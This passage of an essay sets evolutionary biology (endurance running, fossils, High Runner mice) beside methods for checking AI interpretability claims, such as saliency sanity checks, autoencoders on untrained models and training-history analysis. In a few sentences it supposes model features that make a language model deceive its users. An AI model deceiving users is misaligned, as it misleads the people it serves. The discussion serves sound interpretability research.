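Suppose the list has 60 traits, and the specialists predict whether each should be larger or smaller in *Homo* than in *Australopithecus*. Guessing would get about 30 right. Suppose also that the predictions from running get 38 right, those from walking 35, and those from swimming, the decoy, 31. Running does better than swimming, but only the traits on which running and walking disagree can show which of those two predicts better. If there are nine such traits and running is right about six, the evidence for running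 over walking is weak, because tossing a coin would do at least as well about a quarter of the time.

The procedure would be hard to carry out properly because most people who know enough biomechanics to make the predictions have heard of the running hypothesis and could guess the study's purpose. Fossils found after the predictions are public would be the best test, since nobody could have fitted the predictions to them.

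### Saliency maps and random weights

In AI, the best-known control of this kind tests saliency maps, which shade the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and redrew the map at each stage. If a map explains what the network learned, it should change when random weights destroy that learning. For example, if a network computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the simplest kind of map is the pair of weights (*w*₁, *w*₂), so new weights give a new map.

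The researchers tried this on a large network for photographs and on smaller ones for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, did not change however many layers the researchers randomised. Maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM did change. With two other methods, a person could still make out the photographed bird in the maps after several rounds of randomisation, although the maps' positive and negative values were no longer correlated with the original ones.

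The methods that failed seem to trace outlines. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, produced very similar maps. The maps look convincing because the outline of a bird is something a network could sensibly use.

In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training pictures. The networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. The Guided Backprop map for a handwritten zero still marked most of the digit as relevant. Adebayo and colleagues compare this to an explanation of medical scans that stays the same after someone assigns the diagnoses at random.

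Researchers still use the weight test. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) reports that its maps change as the weights become random, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) finds that the amount of change depends on the network. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless shading would also pass.

### Autoencoders on untrained language models

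Sparse autoencoders face the same question. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on Pythia, a family of open language models, using sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared each trained model with three untrained versions:

- one with every weight random but of a realistic size
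- one that kept the trained model's vectors for individual tokens and randomised the rest
- the model as it stood before training began

As a further control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so that a repeated word gave the model a different input each time.

A language model then labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored the labels with the fuzzing test. For the largest model, the scores from the trained and untrained versions overlapped. Only the noise control scored close to chance. In the untrained models, one feature was most active on the word "small" and another on "papers".

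An untrained network can have such features because each word enters it as a fixed list of numbers. Suppose that the activity **x** is a sum of two directions, *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂. Multiplying it by any matrix of weights **W** gives

**Wx** = *f*₁(**Wd**₁) + *f*₂(**Wd**₂)

The directions have changed, but the activity is still a sum of two directions, with the same *f*s. So an autoencoder can still find a direction for "small" after a layer of random multiplication. Real layers do more than multiply, but in small simulations Heap and colleagues found that random layers may even make the activity sparser. They don't claim to know which effect matters more in language models.

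The label "small" is correct for such a feature, because the feature responds to that word. But it doesn't follow that training produced the feature, or that the network uses it.

Heap and colleagues also found evidence in favour of autoencoders. They measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens with the entropy −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each token's share of the activity. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of three. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, while in the untrained versions it was generally lower and the features did not become more complex with depth. Only trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels, a difference that the usual average score does not show. The scores for untrained versions were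 also relatively low in the smallest models, so the problem seems to grow with the size of the network.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Randomising the autoencoder instead of the language model tests whether the autoencoder has to learn the right directions to score well. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial data whose true directions they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point by adding about 20 of them together. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with the correct dictionary size and number of active entries.

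When some directions were much more common than others, as in real language models, all four autoencoders reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent, while another type recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions and still reproduced about 67 per cent of the variation. So autoencoders can find the true directions, but reproducing the data well is poor evidence that they have done so.

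Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real models, mainly Google's Gemma 2 2B. They trained some autoencoders normally and restricted what others could learn. Of the restricted ones, some had fixed random directions, some had directions that could move only a limited distance from a random start, and some had a fixed random rule for what activates each entry.

| Test | Fully trained | With random parts |
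|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy at detecting a concept from one entry | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These figures are less damaging than they look, because most of the close matches come from the autoencoders whose directions could move. Those with completely fixed directions reproduced only 58 per cent of the variation and scored about 0.6 at changing facts. They detected concepts about as well as fully trained ones, probably because a dictionary with more than 70,000 entries will contain some that match a concept by chance.

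The directions that could move also had more freedom than "near random" suggests. Their cosine similarity to the starting direction had to stay at 0.8 or above, which allows a turn of up to 37 degrees. Suppose an entry starts at **r** and the most useful direction is **t**, at right angles to it. The entry can move to 0.8**r** + 0.6**t**, which has a similarity of 0.6 to **t**. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so an entry can learn a great deal and still count as close to its random start.

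Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Average scores don't refute an individual feature that has passed its own interventions, such as the planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But some interventions call for caution. In the fact-changing test, training selects which of the many entries to swap between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo". A large enough set of random directions can do much of the same job, so success with the set is not evidence for the label on any one entry.

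### A significance test against untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a routine version of these checks. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to *B* randomised copies, and gives each result a score. If *k* of the copies score at least as well as the trained network, then

*p* = (1 + *k*)/(*B* + 1)

A small *p* means that a random network would rarely do as well. With 100 copies, the smallest possible *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

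The paper applies this test to probes. One set of probes predicted from BERT's activity whether a film review was positive. They did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer were they significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, because the comparison measures only what the trained layers add, and much of the information is already present in the vectors for individual words and survives random layers.

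A third set of probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activity of Pythia 160M. The word vectors alone gave an *R*² of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers lowered it to about 0.38. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so in this case training had added something. A researcher who compared the probes only with guessing would have credited the layers with information that was already in the word vectors.

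Instead of randomising every weight, a researcher can use an early checkpoint as the comparison to test whether a feature depends on the later part of training, or randomise a single layer to test that layer's role. Some researchers would rather improve their methods than add statistics, but the paper argues that many recent improvements, including random baselines, are themselves statistical controls. It exempts exploratory work, which seems reasonable, since a label offered as a guess needs no control until someone relies on it.

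The test can't show that a label is right. A feature labelled "deception" that really promotes sales talk would probably beat every random network, because random networks don't produce sales talk.

### A microprocessor with known workings

Finding the wrong function is a different error from finding one where none exists, and detecting it requires a system whose functions people already know. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested common neuroscience methods, such as removing parts and recording what makes each part active, on the 6502, a chip found in early home computers. Engineers understand the chip completely, and researchers can do any experiment on it. The results looked plausible but missed how the chip processes information.

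Removing parts can mislead researchers about what those parts do. Suppose a chip that loses a certain transistor can no longer run one program but still runs another. A neuroscientist might conclude that the transistor belongs to a circuit for the first program, when it actually helps to add numbers and the second program happens not to need that kind of addition. The conclusion would be wrong even though the ablation was sound and affected only one of the programs.

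A chip differs from a brain, so methods that fail on one might work on the other. Interpretability researchers can test their methods on a system closer to the ones they study by building a neural network that runs a known program. But a network forced to follow the program may not resemble networks that learn freely, and if researchers train it in the ordinary way, they can't be sure that it learned the program they had in mind.

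### Several explanations of one network

Sometimes too many explanations pass a test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute this as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both methods give the same outputs, but only the first needs a step that checks whether both inputs are 1.

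The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to test every part of it. They found 85 sub-networks that computed XOR perfectly by themselves and, for each, an average of 536 ways to read the units as logical steps that fitted the activity. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two formulas and searching for units that behaved like the steps of each when the researchers intervened on them. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula. These totals overstate the number of rival formulas, because the researchers also count two explanations as incompatible when both place the same formula in different units.

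As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations based on sub-networks rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond four did not reduce it further. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working sub-networks. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Nobody has counted explanations this way in a large language model, which uses its units for far more tasks, so the numbers there could be very different.

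*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simpler example and a partial solution. Two units, A and B, each copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is at 1. The network still works if a researcher removes either unit, so the explanation that A alone produces the output passes the test, and so does the explanation that B alone does. But if the researcher keeps the input at 0 and sets A to 1, the output becomes 1, which B alone cannot explain. Setting B to 1 instead rules out A alone in the same way. Only the explanation that includes both units fits these results. In a large model, though, nobody knows in advance which changes will distinguish the explanations.

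Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that it doesn't matter how many explanations pass, as long as the one a researcher uses can predict and control the network. This is fair for the cases the researcher has tested, but riskier when someone uses the explanation for a new purpose. For example, if A and B can each make a model deceive its user, and a developer accepts "A does it" and switches off only A, the model will still deceive people.

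## Evidence from origins: fossils, breeding experiments and training runs

Researchers can test a claim that a trait arose for a behaviour by checking which came first, because a trait that existed before the behaviour cannot have first arisen for it. If *Australopithecus* had long legs before any hominin ran far, running doesn't explain why long legs first evolved, though it could explain why they later became longer. Finding that the trait appeared after the behaviour supports the claim only weakly, since the trait could have spread for some other reason.

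Nobody knows when endurance running began. Behaviour rarely fossilises, and a date inferred from the running traits can't be used to show that those traits arose for running. The evidence for walking is better. Raichlen, Gordon and colleagues (2010), in *Laetoli Footprints Preserve Earliest Direct Evidence of Human-Like Bipedal Biomechanics*, used an experiment with human walkers to interpret footprints that hominins left in Tanzania 3.6 million years ago. The prints most resembled those made by the economical, straight-legged walk of living people. That kind of walking therefore didn't require traits that first appeared in *Homo*, although those traits could have improved it.

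### When the running traits appeared

Pontzer objected in 2012 that long legs and several other traits predated *Homo*. Pontzer (2017), in *Economy and Endurance in Human Evolution*, sets out a longer sequence. The earliest hominins walked on two legs but kept ape-like hind limbs, which made walking less economical, and they probably lost endurance because two limbs now did the work of four. *Australopithecus* had longer hind limbs, a straighter posture and a stiff midfoot. It probably walked about as economically as people do but tired sooner. Larger limb joints and a spring-like arch then appeared in *Homo* in a "somewhat mosaic" way, and the full set is apparent only from about one million years ago.

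That is roughly a million years after Bramble and Lieberman's date for the origin of endurance running. If a single change in behaviour had transformed the body, most of the traits should have appeared fairly close together. Scattered dates suggest that either selection for running lasted a very long time or the traits had several causes. Pontzer adds that endurance seems to have increased along with brain size and metabolic rate, so a broader change in how *Homo* lived and used energy may have been involved.

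Some of the scatter could also come from gaps in the fossil record. If a trait existed for a period *R* and the *n* fossils that show it fall at random times within that period, the oldest fossil is on average *R*/(*n* + 1) younger than the trait. For a trait that lasted two million years and is known from four fossils, the average gap is 400,000 years, and about one time in eight it is more than 800,000. So two traits that arose together could easily seem half a million years apart.

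The disagreement about long legs is partly about degree. Pontzer described an increase in hind limb length from earlier hominins to *Australopithecus*, while Bramble and Lieberman described a later increase, from *Australopithecus afarensis* to *Homo erectus*. Both can be right, in which case running cannot explain the first increase but could explain some of the second.

A walker can push off well from a stiff midfoot, but Bramble and Lieberman's argument depends on an arch that stretches and recoils. Pontzer attributes the stiff midfoot to *Australopithecus* and the springy arch to *Homo*, so evidence that the stiff midfoot is old does not show that the springy arch is too.

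Specialists disagree about which *Australopithecus* species had an arched foot. *The Foot and Ankle of Australopithecus sediba* (Zipfel, DeSilva and colleagues, 2011) reported some evidence of a human-like arch and Achilles tendon in *A. sediba*, which lived in South Africa about two million years ago. *Rearfoot posture of Australopithecus sediba* (Prang, 2015) found the angles of its ankle and heel bones indistinguishable from those of African apes and concluded that it probably had no arch. Prang accepts that isolated fossils support an arch in the much older *A. afarensis*. If he is right about both species, hominins either lost the arch in some lineages or evolved it more than once. An early arch in one species would then not establish when the ancestors of *Homo* acquired theirs.

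*Lucy's Flat Feet* reports that researchers disagree about which bones reveal an arch, and that some living people walk normally and without pain on flat feet. *The evolution of compliance in the human lateral mid-foot* found that humans and other great apes have overlapping ranges of pressure under the outer midfoot. An arch in the bones may therefore be a poor guide to how a fossil foot worked.

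### Two readings of the same heel bones

Bramble and Lieberman's claim about the Achilles tendon was easier to refute because they gave a date. They proposed that a long tendon evolved some time after three million years ago, probably in *Homo*, because the groove where the tendon attached is only as large as a chimpanzee's on three *A. afarensis* heel bones from Hadar in Ethiopia. McNutt and DeSilva measured two of the same bones, which are 3.2 million years old, and concluded in *Evidence for an elongated Achilles tendon in Australopithecus* (2020) that the tendon was already long.

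They looked at a smooth patch just above the attachment, where a small sac keeps the tendon from rubbing on the bone. Expecting longer tendons to need larger patches, they photographed heel bones from 12 kinds of monkey, ape and human. Let *x* be the patch's share of the combined area of patch and attachment, and *y* the tendon's share of the combined length of muscle and tendon. The averages for the 12 groups fit the line

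*y* = 2.71*x* − 0.87

For the Hadar bones, *x* is 0.575 and 0.530, which gives tendon lengths of 69 and 57 per cent of the total. Published figures are 53 to 65 per cent for humans and 7.5 per cent for chimpanzees.

The line fits the averages well (*R*² = 0.83), but a fossil is a single individual. Among living people, *x* has a standard deviation of 0.09. Multiplying that by the line's slope of 2.71 gives 24 percentage points of predicted tendon length, far more than McNutt and DeSilva's 7-point margin. They also don't know whether people with larger patches have longer tendons. Only one of the two Hadar bones lies outside the range of living great apes.

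The formula gives a shorter tendon, 40 per cent, for *A. sediba*, even though it lived more than a million years after the Hadar hominins. It gives 39 per cent for *Ekembo*, a 17.8-million-year-old ape, and living gibbons have 36 to 45 per cent. A fairly long tendon might therefore be an old trait that the great apes lost. McNutt and DeSilva consider the question unresolved, partly because the ankle of the early hominin *Ardipithecus* suggests a short tendon.

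McNutt and DeSilva point out that Bramble and Lieberman never claimed that every running trait arose at once, and suggest that *A. afarensis* may occasionally have run. This is a fair defence of the general hypothesis, but a long tendon 3.2 million years ago would still contradict the date Bramble and Lieberman proposed for this trait. The tendon could also have first lengthened for walking, since it stores some energy in walking too. Two measurements of the same bones support opposite conclusions, so the date is best treated as unknown.

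### Simulating a running *Australopithecus*

The tendon's length strongly affects how well *A. afarensis* could have run. Bates, McCormack and colleagues (2024), in *Running performance in Australopithecus afarensis*, built a computer model of the skeleton known as Lucy. They estimated the size of her leg muscles from the bone surfaces, using living apes as a guide, and had a program search for the patterns of muscle activity that made the model run fastest. A human model built the same way closely matched real people's top speed.

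Since nobody knows what Lucy's calf was like, the researchers tried two versions. The human-like calf had short muscle fibres and a long Achilles tendon. The ape-like calf had long fibres and a tendon more than 80 per cent shorter. They also varied the total amount of muscle.

| Body | Amount of muscle | Calf | Top speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucy | Chimpanzee-like | Ape-like | 6.3 |
| Lucy | Estimated from her bones | Ape-like | 8.2 |
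| Lucy | Estimated from her bones | Human-like | 15.3 |
| Lucy | Human-like | Human-like | 17.9 |
| Human | Human | Ape-like | 16.7 |
| Human | Human | Human | 28.4 |

The model of Lucy could run even with the least favourable muscles, but with an ape-like calf it could not have kept up with an ordinary jogger. With Lucy's estimated amount of muscle, the ape-like calf also raised the model's cost of transport by 42 per cent, from 5.21 to 7.42 kilojoules per kilogram per kilometre. Giving the human model an ape-like calf raised its cost of transport by about 88 per cent. Part of the increase came from the thigh muscles, which worked harder because both models also ran with more bent knees. These results support the tendon's role in running much more strongly than the experiments on living people do, though they come from models and from a change to the calf far larger than the differences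 among people.

All versions of the Lucy model used 1.7 to 2.9 times as much energy per kilogram as the normal human model. But small animals generally use more energy per kilogram, and the Lucy model weighed only about 22 kilograms. With a human-like calf, its energy use was within the normal range for mammals and birds of that size.

Muscles and tendons could not close the gap in top speed. Bates and colleagues attribute what remained to Lucy's proportions, with a relatively large upper body and arms and short legs. Some of the gap reflects small size alone, which researchers allow for with the Froude number:

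Fr = *v*²/(*gℓ*)

Here *v* is speed, *g* is the acceleration of gravity and *ℓ* is usually the length of the leg. Lucy's highest value was 4.57 and the human's was 7. Because the formula squares speed, her speed relative to her size was √(4.57/7), or 81 per cent, of the human's, compared with 63 per cent in kilometres per hour. Allowing for size would therefore remove about half of the difference in speed, and selection for larger bodies could have produced that half without any selection for running.

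The simulations count against one part of the 2004 argument. Bramble and Lieberman had suggested that runners needed stronger bones, but the stress in the middle of Lucy's leg bones never exceeded about a third of what running animals typically experience. Her bones were already strong enough for her to run as fast as her muscles allowed. The researchers did not test her joints, which are more important to the argument than bone strength.

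Pontzer, who has criticised the hypothesis on timing, told Scientific American that the study was "a very thorough approach". Bates and colleagues conclude that key features of the human body evolved "specifically for improved running performance" and were not merely a by-product of better walking. This goes beyond their results, because they did not test how much the same changes would have helped walking. Their models also did not simulate fatigue. They describe the wider range of endurance running speeds as a by-product of a higher top speed, which would fit selection for sprinting at least as well. The models leave out arm swing and trunk rotation, so the study cannot test the traits of the shoulders and waist.

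If McNutt and DeSilva are right about the tendon, the slower versions of Lucy are unrealistic, and the largest energy saving in the simulations was possible before *Homo* existed. The remaining changes in *Homo* would then be mostly in size, proportions and the amount of muscle.

### Mice bred for running

Fossils can date a trait, but they can't show which traits selection for running would produce. A long-term breeding experiment on mice can help show this. *Large changes in detected selection signatures after a selection limit in mice* describes how researchers bought 224 genetically varied laboratory mice in 1993, let them breed at random for two generations and divided their descendants into eight closed lines. In each generation of the four lines randomly chosen to be High Runners, young mice get a running wheel for six days, and the male and female from each family that run furthest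 on the last two days become parents. In the four control lines, the researchers choose parents without regard to running.

*Trade-offs in muscle physiology in selectively bred high runner mice* (Castro, Garland and colleagues, 2022) reports that the selected lines stopped improving after roughly 17 to 27 generations, by which time they ran about three times as far as the controls. These mice also had more endurance on a treadmill, larger hearts and larger brains. With 25-year human generations, 27 generations would take less than 700 years, so lack of time is no objection to the endurance running hypothesis.

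Having four lines of each kind is important because small populations drift. Each line has about ten breeding pairs, and since every family contributes equally, its effective population size *N* is about 40. If half the variation in a trait is inherited (*h*² = 0.5), a line typically drifts by √(*h*²*t*/*N*), or about half a standard deviation, in *t* = 21 generations. Two lines would then typically differ by about 0.7 standard deviations through chance alone, so a researcher who compared one selected line with one control would often find differences unrelated to running. There are 70 ways to choose four lines from eight, so chance alone would give the four selected lines the four highest values of a trait in only one of 70 experiments on average.

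Three traits from the 2004 list have been studied in these mice. The clearest match is in the leg joints. *Shape-shift* (Schutz, Jamniczky and colleagues, 2014) reviews earlier findings that the High Runners evolved larger heads on their thigh bones, as Bramble and Lieberman's explanation of large human leg joints would predict. The long bones of their hind limbs also became thinner, lighter and more symmetrical.

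The evidence is weaker for the semicircular canals, three fluid-filled loops in the inner ear that sense rotation of the head. Two of them are larger in *Homo erectus* than in *Australopithecus*, and Bramble and Lieberman suggested that the difference helped runners sense the head pitching forward. More agile mammal species also tend to have larger canals. Schutz and colleagues scanned the skulls of mice from all eight lines after 21 generations of selection. After adjusting for body mass, they found that the High Runners' canals were no larger than the controls' but differed in shape.

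So selection for running seems to affect the canals, though not in the way the 2004 list suggests. Schutz and colleagues caution that small species, whose canals are already large for their bodies, may respond differently from large ones. Running on a wheel may also disturb the head less than running on open ground. Half of the mice had lived with a wheel for about eight weeks from soon after weaning, and this changed neither the size nor the shape of their canals. A difference in fossil canals is therefore unlikely to come from how much an individual exercised.

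*Early-life exercise effects on Achilles tendon in mice* (Valencia, Monroy and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that High Runners tend to have longer and thinner Achilles tendons. That finding agrees with the running hypothesis, but the paper's own experiment did not clearly reproduce it. The experiment compared 40 females from one selected line with 40 from one control line and found no significant overall difference in tendon length (*p* = 0.20). Exercise does seem to affect the tendon, but in the opposite direction from the inherited difference. Among the High Runners that got wheels as young adults, those that exercised had shorter tendons than those that did not (*p* = 0.03).

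Neither result is strong evidence. The researchers calculated more than 70 *p*-values, of which about four should fall below 0.05 by chance. Seven did, and three of those were for body mass. The experiment also had only one line of each kind, so drift could have produced or hidden a difference between the lines. This matters less for studying exercise, which is what Valencia and colleagues designed the experiment to do.

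Breeding mice for running favoured a condition that halves the mass of their calf muscles, which an anatomist would hardly have predicted. Some of the founding mice carried a gene variant that causes this "mini-muscle" condition when a mouse inherits two copies. The condition became much more common in the only two selected lines where researchers saw it, and it disappeared from the one control line that had it.

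Castro and colleagues tested a more detailed prediction. One selected line runs fast for a short time each day, and another runs more slowly for longer. The researchers expected the fast line to have fast muscles that tire quickly, and the slow line to have slow muscles that resist fatigue. They stimulated the calf muscles of 31 anaesthetised mice hundreds of times and found the opposite. Muscles from the fast-running line shortened at about 25 millimetres a second and kept 98 per cent of their force, while those from the line that runs longest shortened at 50 and kept 36 per cent. The prediction was based on sound physiology and would have seemed convincing without these measurements.

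The mouse experiment can show that selection for running enlarges certain joints, or that it need not enlarge the ear canals, but not that human ancestors underwent such selection. Mice run on four legs, and a mouse could run further on a wheel because it is more willing to run as well as more able. A match between mouse and human traits is also weaker evidence if selection for something else would have produced it too. Mice bred for jumping or carrying loads might also evolve larger joints, but the experiment had no such lines.

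Breeding experiments show how easily by-products arise. The High Runners' larger brains might help them run or might only accompany other changes. In another experiment, mice bred for longer shin bones also developed longer, flatter and narrower skulls, probably because the bones share parts of their growth process. Someone who found only the skulls might look for an advantage in their shape.

### Saphra's case for studying training

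Neural networks have a much better record of their past than hominins do, but most researchers look only at the finished network. Naomi Saphra calls this habit "interpretability creationism" in an essay in The Gradient. She accepts that gradient descent is not literally evolution, but argues that without a system's history, it is hard to distinguish a pleasing story about it from a useful analysis.

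Her opening example is the cuckoo. Europeans once believed that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest was honoured to have a guest and fed the chick out of Christian hospitality. The host's behaviour fitted this story well. Once people considered how the cuckoo's behaviour had evolved, the host looked like the victim of a parasite.

Saphra says language research has many similar stories, in which a researcher finds a neuron that responds only to certain words, or an attention pattern that resembles grammar, and assumes the model relies on it. She suggests that the structure might instead be vestigial, like the human tailbone, having lost its original use during training. It might also be a side effect of training that never had a use, which she compares to junk DNA. Some structures also depend on others that formed earlier, as complex eyes depended on simple light sensing, and some compete,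 as when an animal with a keen sense of smell relies less on its eyes.

Vestigial features are plausible because networks change so much during training. Early in training, a language model behaves like a simple list of which words tend to follow which, and it learns more complex patterns later. Suppose a feature helps the model guess the next word from the previous one at that early stage. The table gives invented results from removing this feature at four checkpoints.

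| Share of training completed | Feature's average activity | Rise in loss when removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 6 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 6 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 6 | 0.00 |

A researcher who saw only the finished model would find a feature with a clear pattern of activity and no effect. Judging by the earlier rows, the feature probably formed because it lowered the loss, and later parts of the model then took over its function. The feature is vestigial if those parts replaced it completely, or a backup if it still works when they fail. Removing the feature and those parts together would distinguish the two cases.

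How long a vestigial feature lasts depends on the training method. Under plain gradient descent, a weight that no longer affects the loss has a slope of zero and stays where it is. Many developers add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

*w* ← (1 − *ηλ*)*w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

*λ* sets the strength of the decay. With a typical *η* of 0.0003 and *λ* of 0.1, an unused weight shrinks by half in about 23,000 steps. So a feature that became useless early in a long run might disappear, while one that became useless near the end, when *η* is usually much smaller, would probably remain.

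Saphra also uses training history to test the claim that models organise sentences by grammar. Researchers have found that a model represents words more similarly when they are close together in a sentence's grammatical structure, and some take this as evidence for the claim. But the model may represent "football" and "match" similarly because they often occur together. Saphra finds the grammatical explanation more convincing for some models because they learn short-range patterns first, and learn long-range ones more easily when they can build them from short, familiar phrases.

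In her other example, from her own research, she and her colleagues trained text classifiers repeatedly from different random starts. The trained models fell into clusters that handled unfamiliar text differently. The researchers suspected that each run became trapped in one cluster, but one cluster might instead have consisted of slower runs that would eventually join the other. They could not tell which was true from the finished models, so they examined several checkpoints from training. Models near the centre of either cluster became more closely tied to it as training continued, which supported the first explanation, although some models moved to the better cluster.

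Saphra proposes only that anyone who analyses a finished model should repeat the analysis on several earlier checkpoints, which developers have published for some open models, including Pythia. She concedes that watching a model train does not establish causes. That takes experiments, just as biologists who study antibiotic resistance have to expose bacteria to antibiotics instead of waiting for resistance to appear. She also concedes that some claims need no evidence from training, such as the claim that a neuron is active when the input has a certain property. She writes that even ancient people could tell that eyes see, hearts pump blood "and brains are refrigerators". The last example is a joking reminder that people have also been wrong about functions that seemed obvious.

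Both concessions are right, and they narrow the cases in which researchers need to know a feature's history. Researchers who want to switch off a feature that makes a model deceive people need to know what the feature does now, and steering and ablation are the best tests of that. They also need its history if they claim that training produced the feature for that purpose, or if they expect the next model to have it too.

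### Changing what happens during training

In a later interview, Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra describes a language model trained to fill in hidden words. The model developed a certain internal structure and immediately afterwards became much better at some difficult grammatical tasks. She argues that if a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should arise together.

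This is a stronger version of the argument from fossils, because a researcher can save checkpoints often enough to avoid long gaps in the record and can measure the ability directly instead of inferring it from the structure. An ability that appeared after the structure also cannot have caused it. But some third change in the model could still have caused both. Similarly, children get their adult teeth at about the age they learn to read, but neither causes the other.

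A better test would be to prevent the structure from forming, as Leavitt and Morcos did by penalizing class selectivity in neurons. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that class-selective neurons, which the networks turned out not to need, might be vestigial. To show that the neurons were once useful, as vestigial parts must have been, researchers would have to apply the penalty only early in training and find that the networks learned more slowly. If early suppression also did no harm, the neurons would be better explained as a side effect.

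The timing of a penalty can therefore help to distinguish several possibilities for a structure that seems to support grammar:

- If suppressing it throughout training prevents the ability, the model needs the structure to learn grammar in the usual way.
- If suppressing it only at the start does lasting damage, other parts of the model probably depend on its having formed early.
- If the model learns grammar equally well without it, the structure is one of several solutions or a side effect.

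Such experiments need controls too, because a penalty can slow learning just by interfering with training. The researcher should apply a penalty of similar strength to an unrelated structure and compare how much each one impairs learning. The structure may also survive in a form the penalty doesn't detect, for example spread over several neurons so that no single one looks selective.

A feature can exist because of what a model happened to learn first, even if a different one would have suited the final task better. As a student, Saphra trained networks on informal social media text. A natural plan was to start with the more regular prose of the *Wall Street Journal* and switch once the model had learned its structure. She says that starting with a simple task was "poison" for larger models, because they settled on easy solutions.

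### Repeating the training run

The mouse experiment had eight lines, but many claims about features come from a single trained model. Saphra complains that much research ignores random variation between training runs. She also thinks this variation is useful, and in one recent project she and her colleagues looked for correlations between internal structure and behaviour across many runs. If models with more of a structure also generalise better, and other differences have been ruled out, the structure is probably linked to better generalisation.

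This takes a fair number of runs. With five runs, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to pass the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, and with 20 it has to exceed about 0.44. Some runs also go better than others in every respect, which could make a structure and an ability correlate even if they have no direct connection. Developers of large models seldom release checkpoints, and a second run even less often, so outsiders can mostly do this work only on smaller models.

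Researchers studying features from a sparse autoencoder can repeat the training of either the autoencoder or the model. Training a new autoencoder on the same model is like having a second anatomist dissect the same body. If the two autoencoders learn different features, the difference comes from the method, because the model has not changed. Retraining the model from a new random start is more like letting a lineage evolve a second time, and only this can show whether training the model tends to produce the feature.

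The two comparisons need different measurements. When both autoencoders were trained on the same model, a researcher can check whether a feature from one points in nearly the same direction as a feature from the other. This doesn't work across models, because the fifth neuron in one model doesn't correspond to the fifth neuron in another. Instead, the researcher can run the same text through both models and check whether the two features are active on the same words.

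Researchers can reach a wrong conclusion if they confuse training more models with training more autoencoders on the same model. Suppose that ten models all represent deception, but an autoencoder has a 60 per cent chance of giving it a separate entry. A researcher who trains one autoencoder on each model will find the feature in about six of them and may conclude that only some training runs produce it. If the researcher trains three autoencoders per model and their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss the feature in a given model is 0.4³, or about 6 per cent.

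A feature that recurs in every model may still have no function. Bones are white in every vertebrate lineage because of what bone is made of. Similarly, a feature for a common word might appear in every training run, since Heap and colleagues found such features even in untrained models. Repeated runs, like single runs, therefore need to be compared with untrained models.

A feature can also be useful without appearing in every replicate. The mini-muscle condition spread in only two of the four selected lines, although all four ended up running about three times as far as the controls. Selection for running probably favoured the condition wherever it was available, but a biologist who accepted only changes found in every line would have dismissed it.

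## Evidence of benefit in use: hunting returns and practical tasks

The High Runner mice evolved because researchers bred from the animals that ran furthest. Early humans were not selectively bred, so if selection favoured the better runners among them, running must have brought them some benefit, usually suggested to be food. Treadmill experiments can't measure that benefit. Interventions on a feature have a similar limit, because a feature can change what a network does without affecting its performance on any task that people care about.

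### Ten hunts in the Kalahari

Persistence hunting means chasing an animal, usually in the heat, until it is too exhausted to flee. In 2004 Bramble and Lieberman suspected that this method used too much energy for the meat it yielded. Liebenberg (2006) disagreed in *Persistence Hunting by Modern Hunter-Gatherers*, citing ten hunts by !Xo and /Gwi men in Botswana between 1985 and 2001.

The men drank as much water as they could and set out in the hottest part of the day, at up to 42 °C. The prey was nearly always a kudu, an antelope of about 230 kilograms, which easily outran them and then stopped in the shade. They followed its footprints, chased it again before it had recovered, and repeated this for hours. In a successful hunt, the kudu collapsed or stood still, and a hunter killed it with a spear.

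Liebenberg also recorded what the men caught by other methods during 46 days of hunting without dogs.

| Method | Attempts | Successful | Meat per day (kg) |
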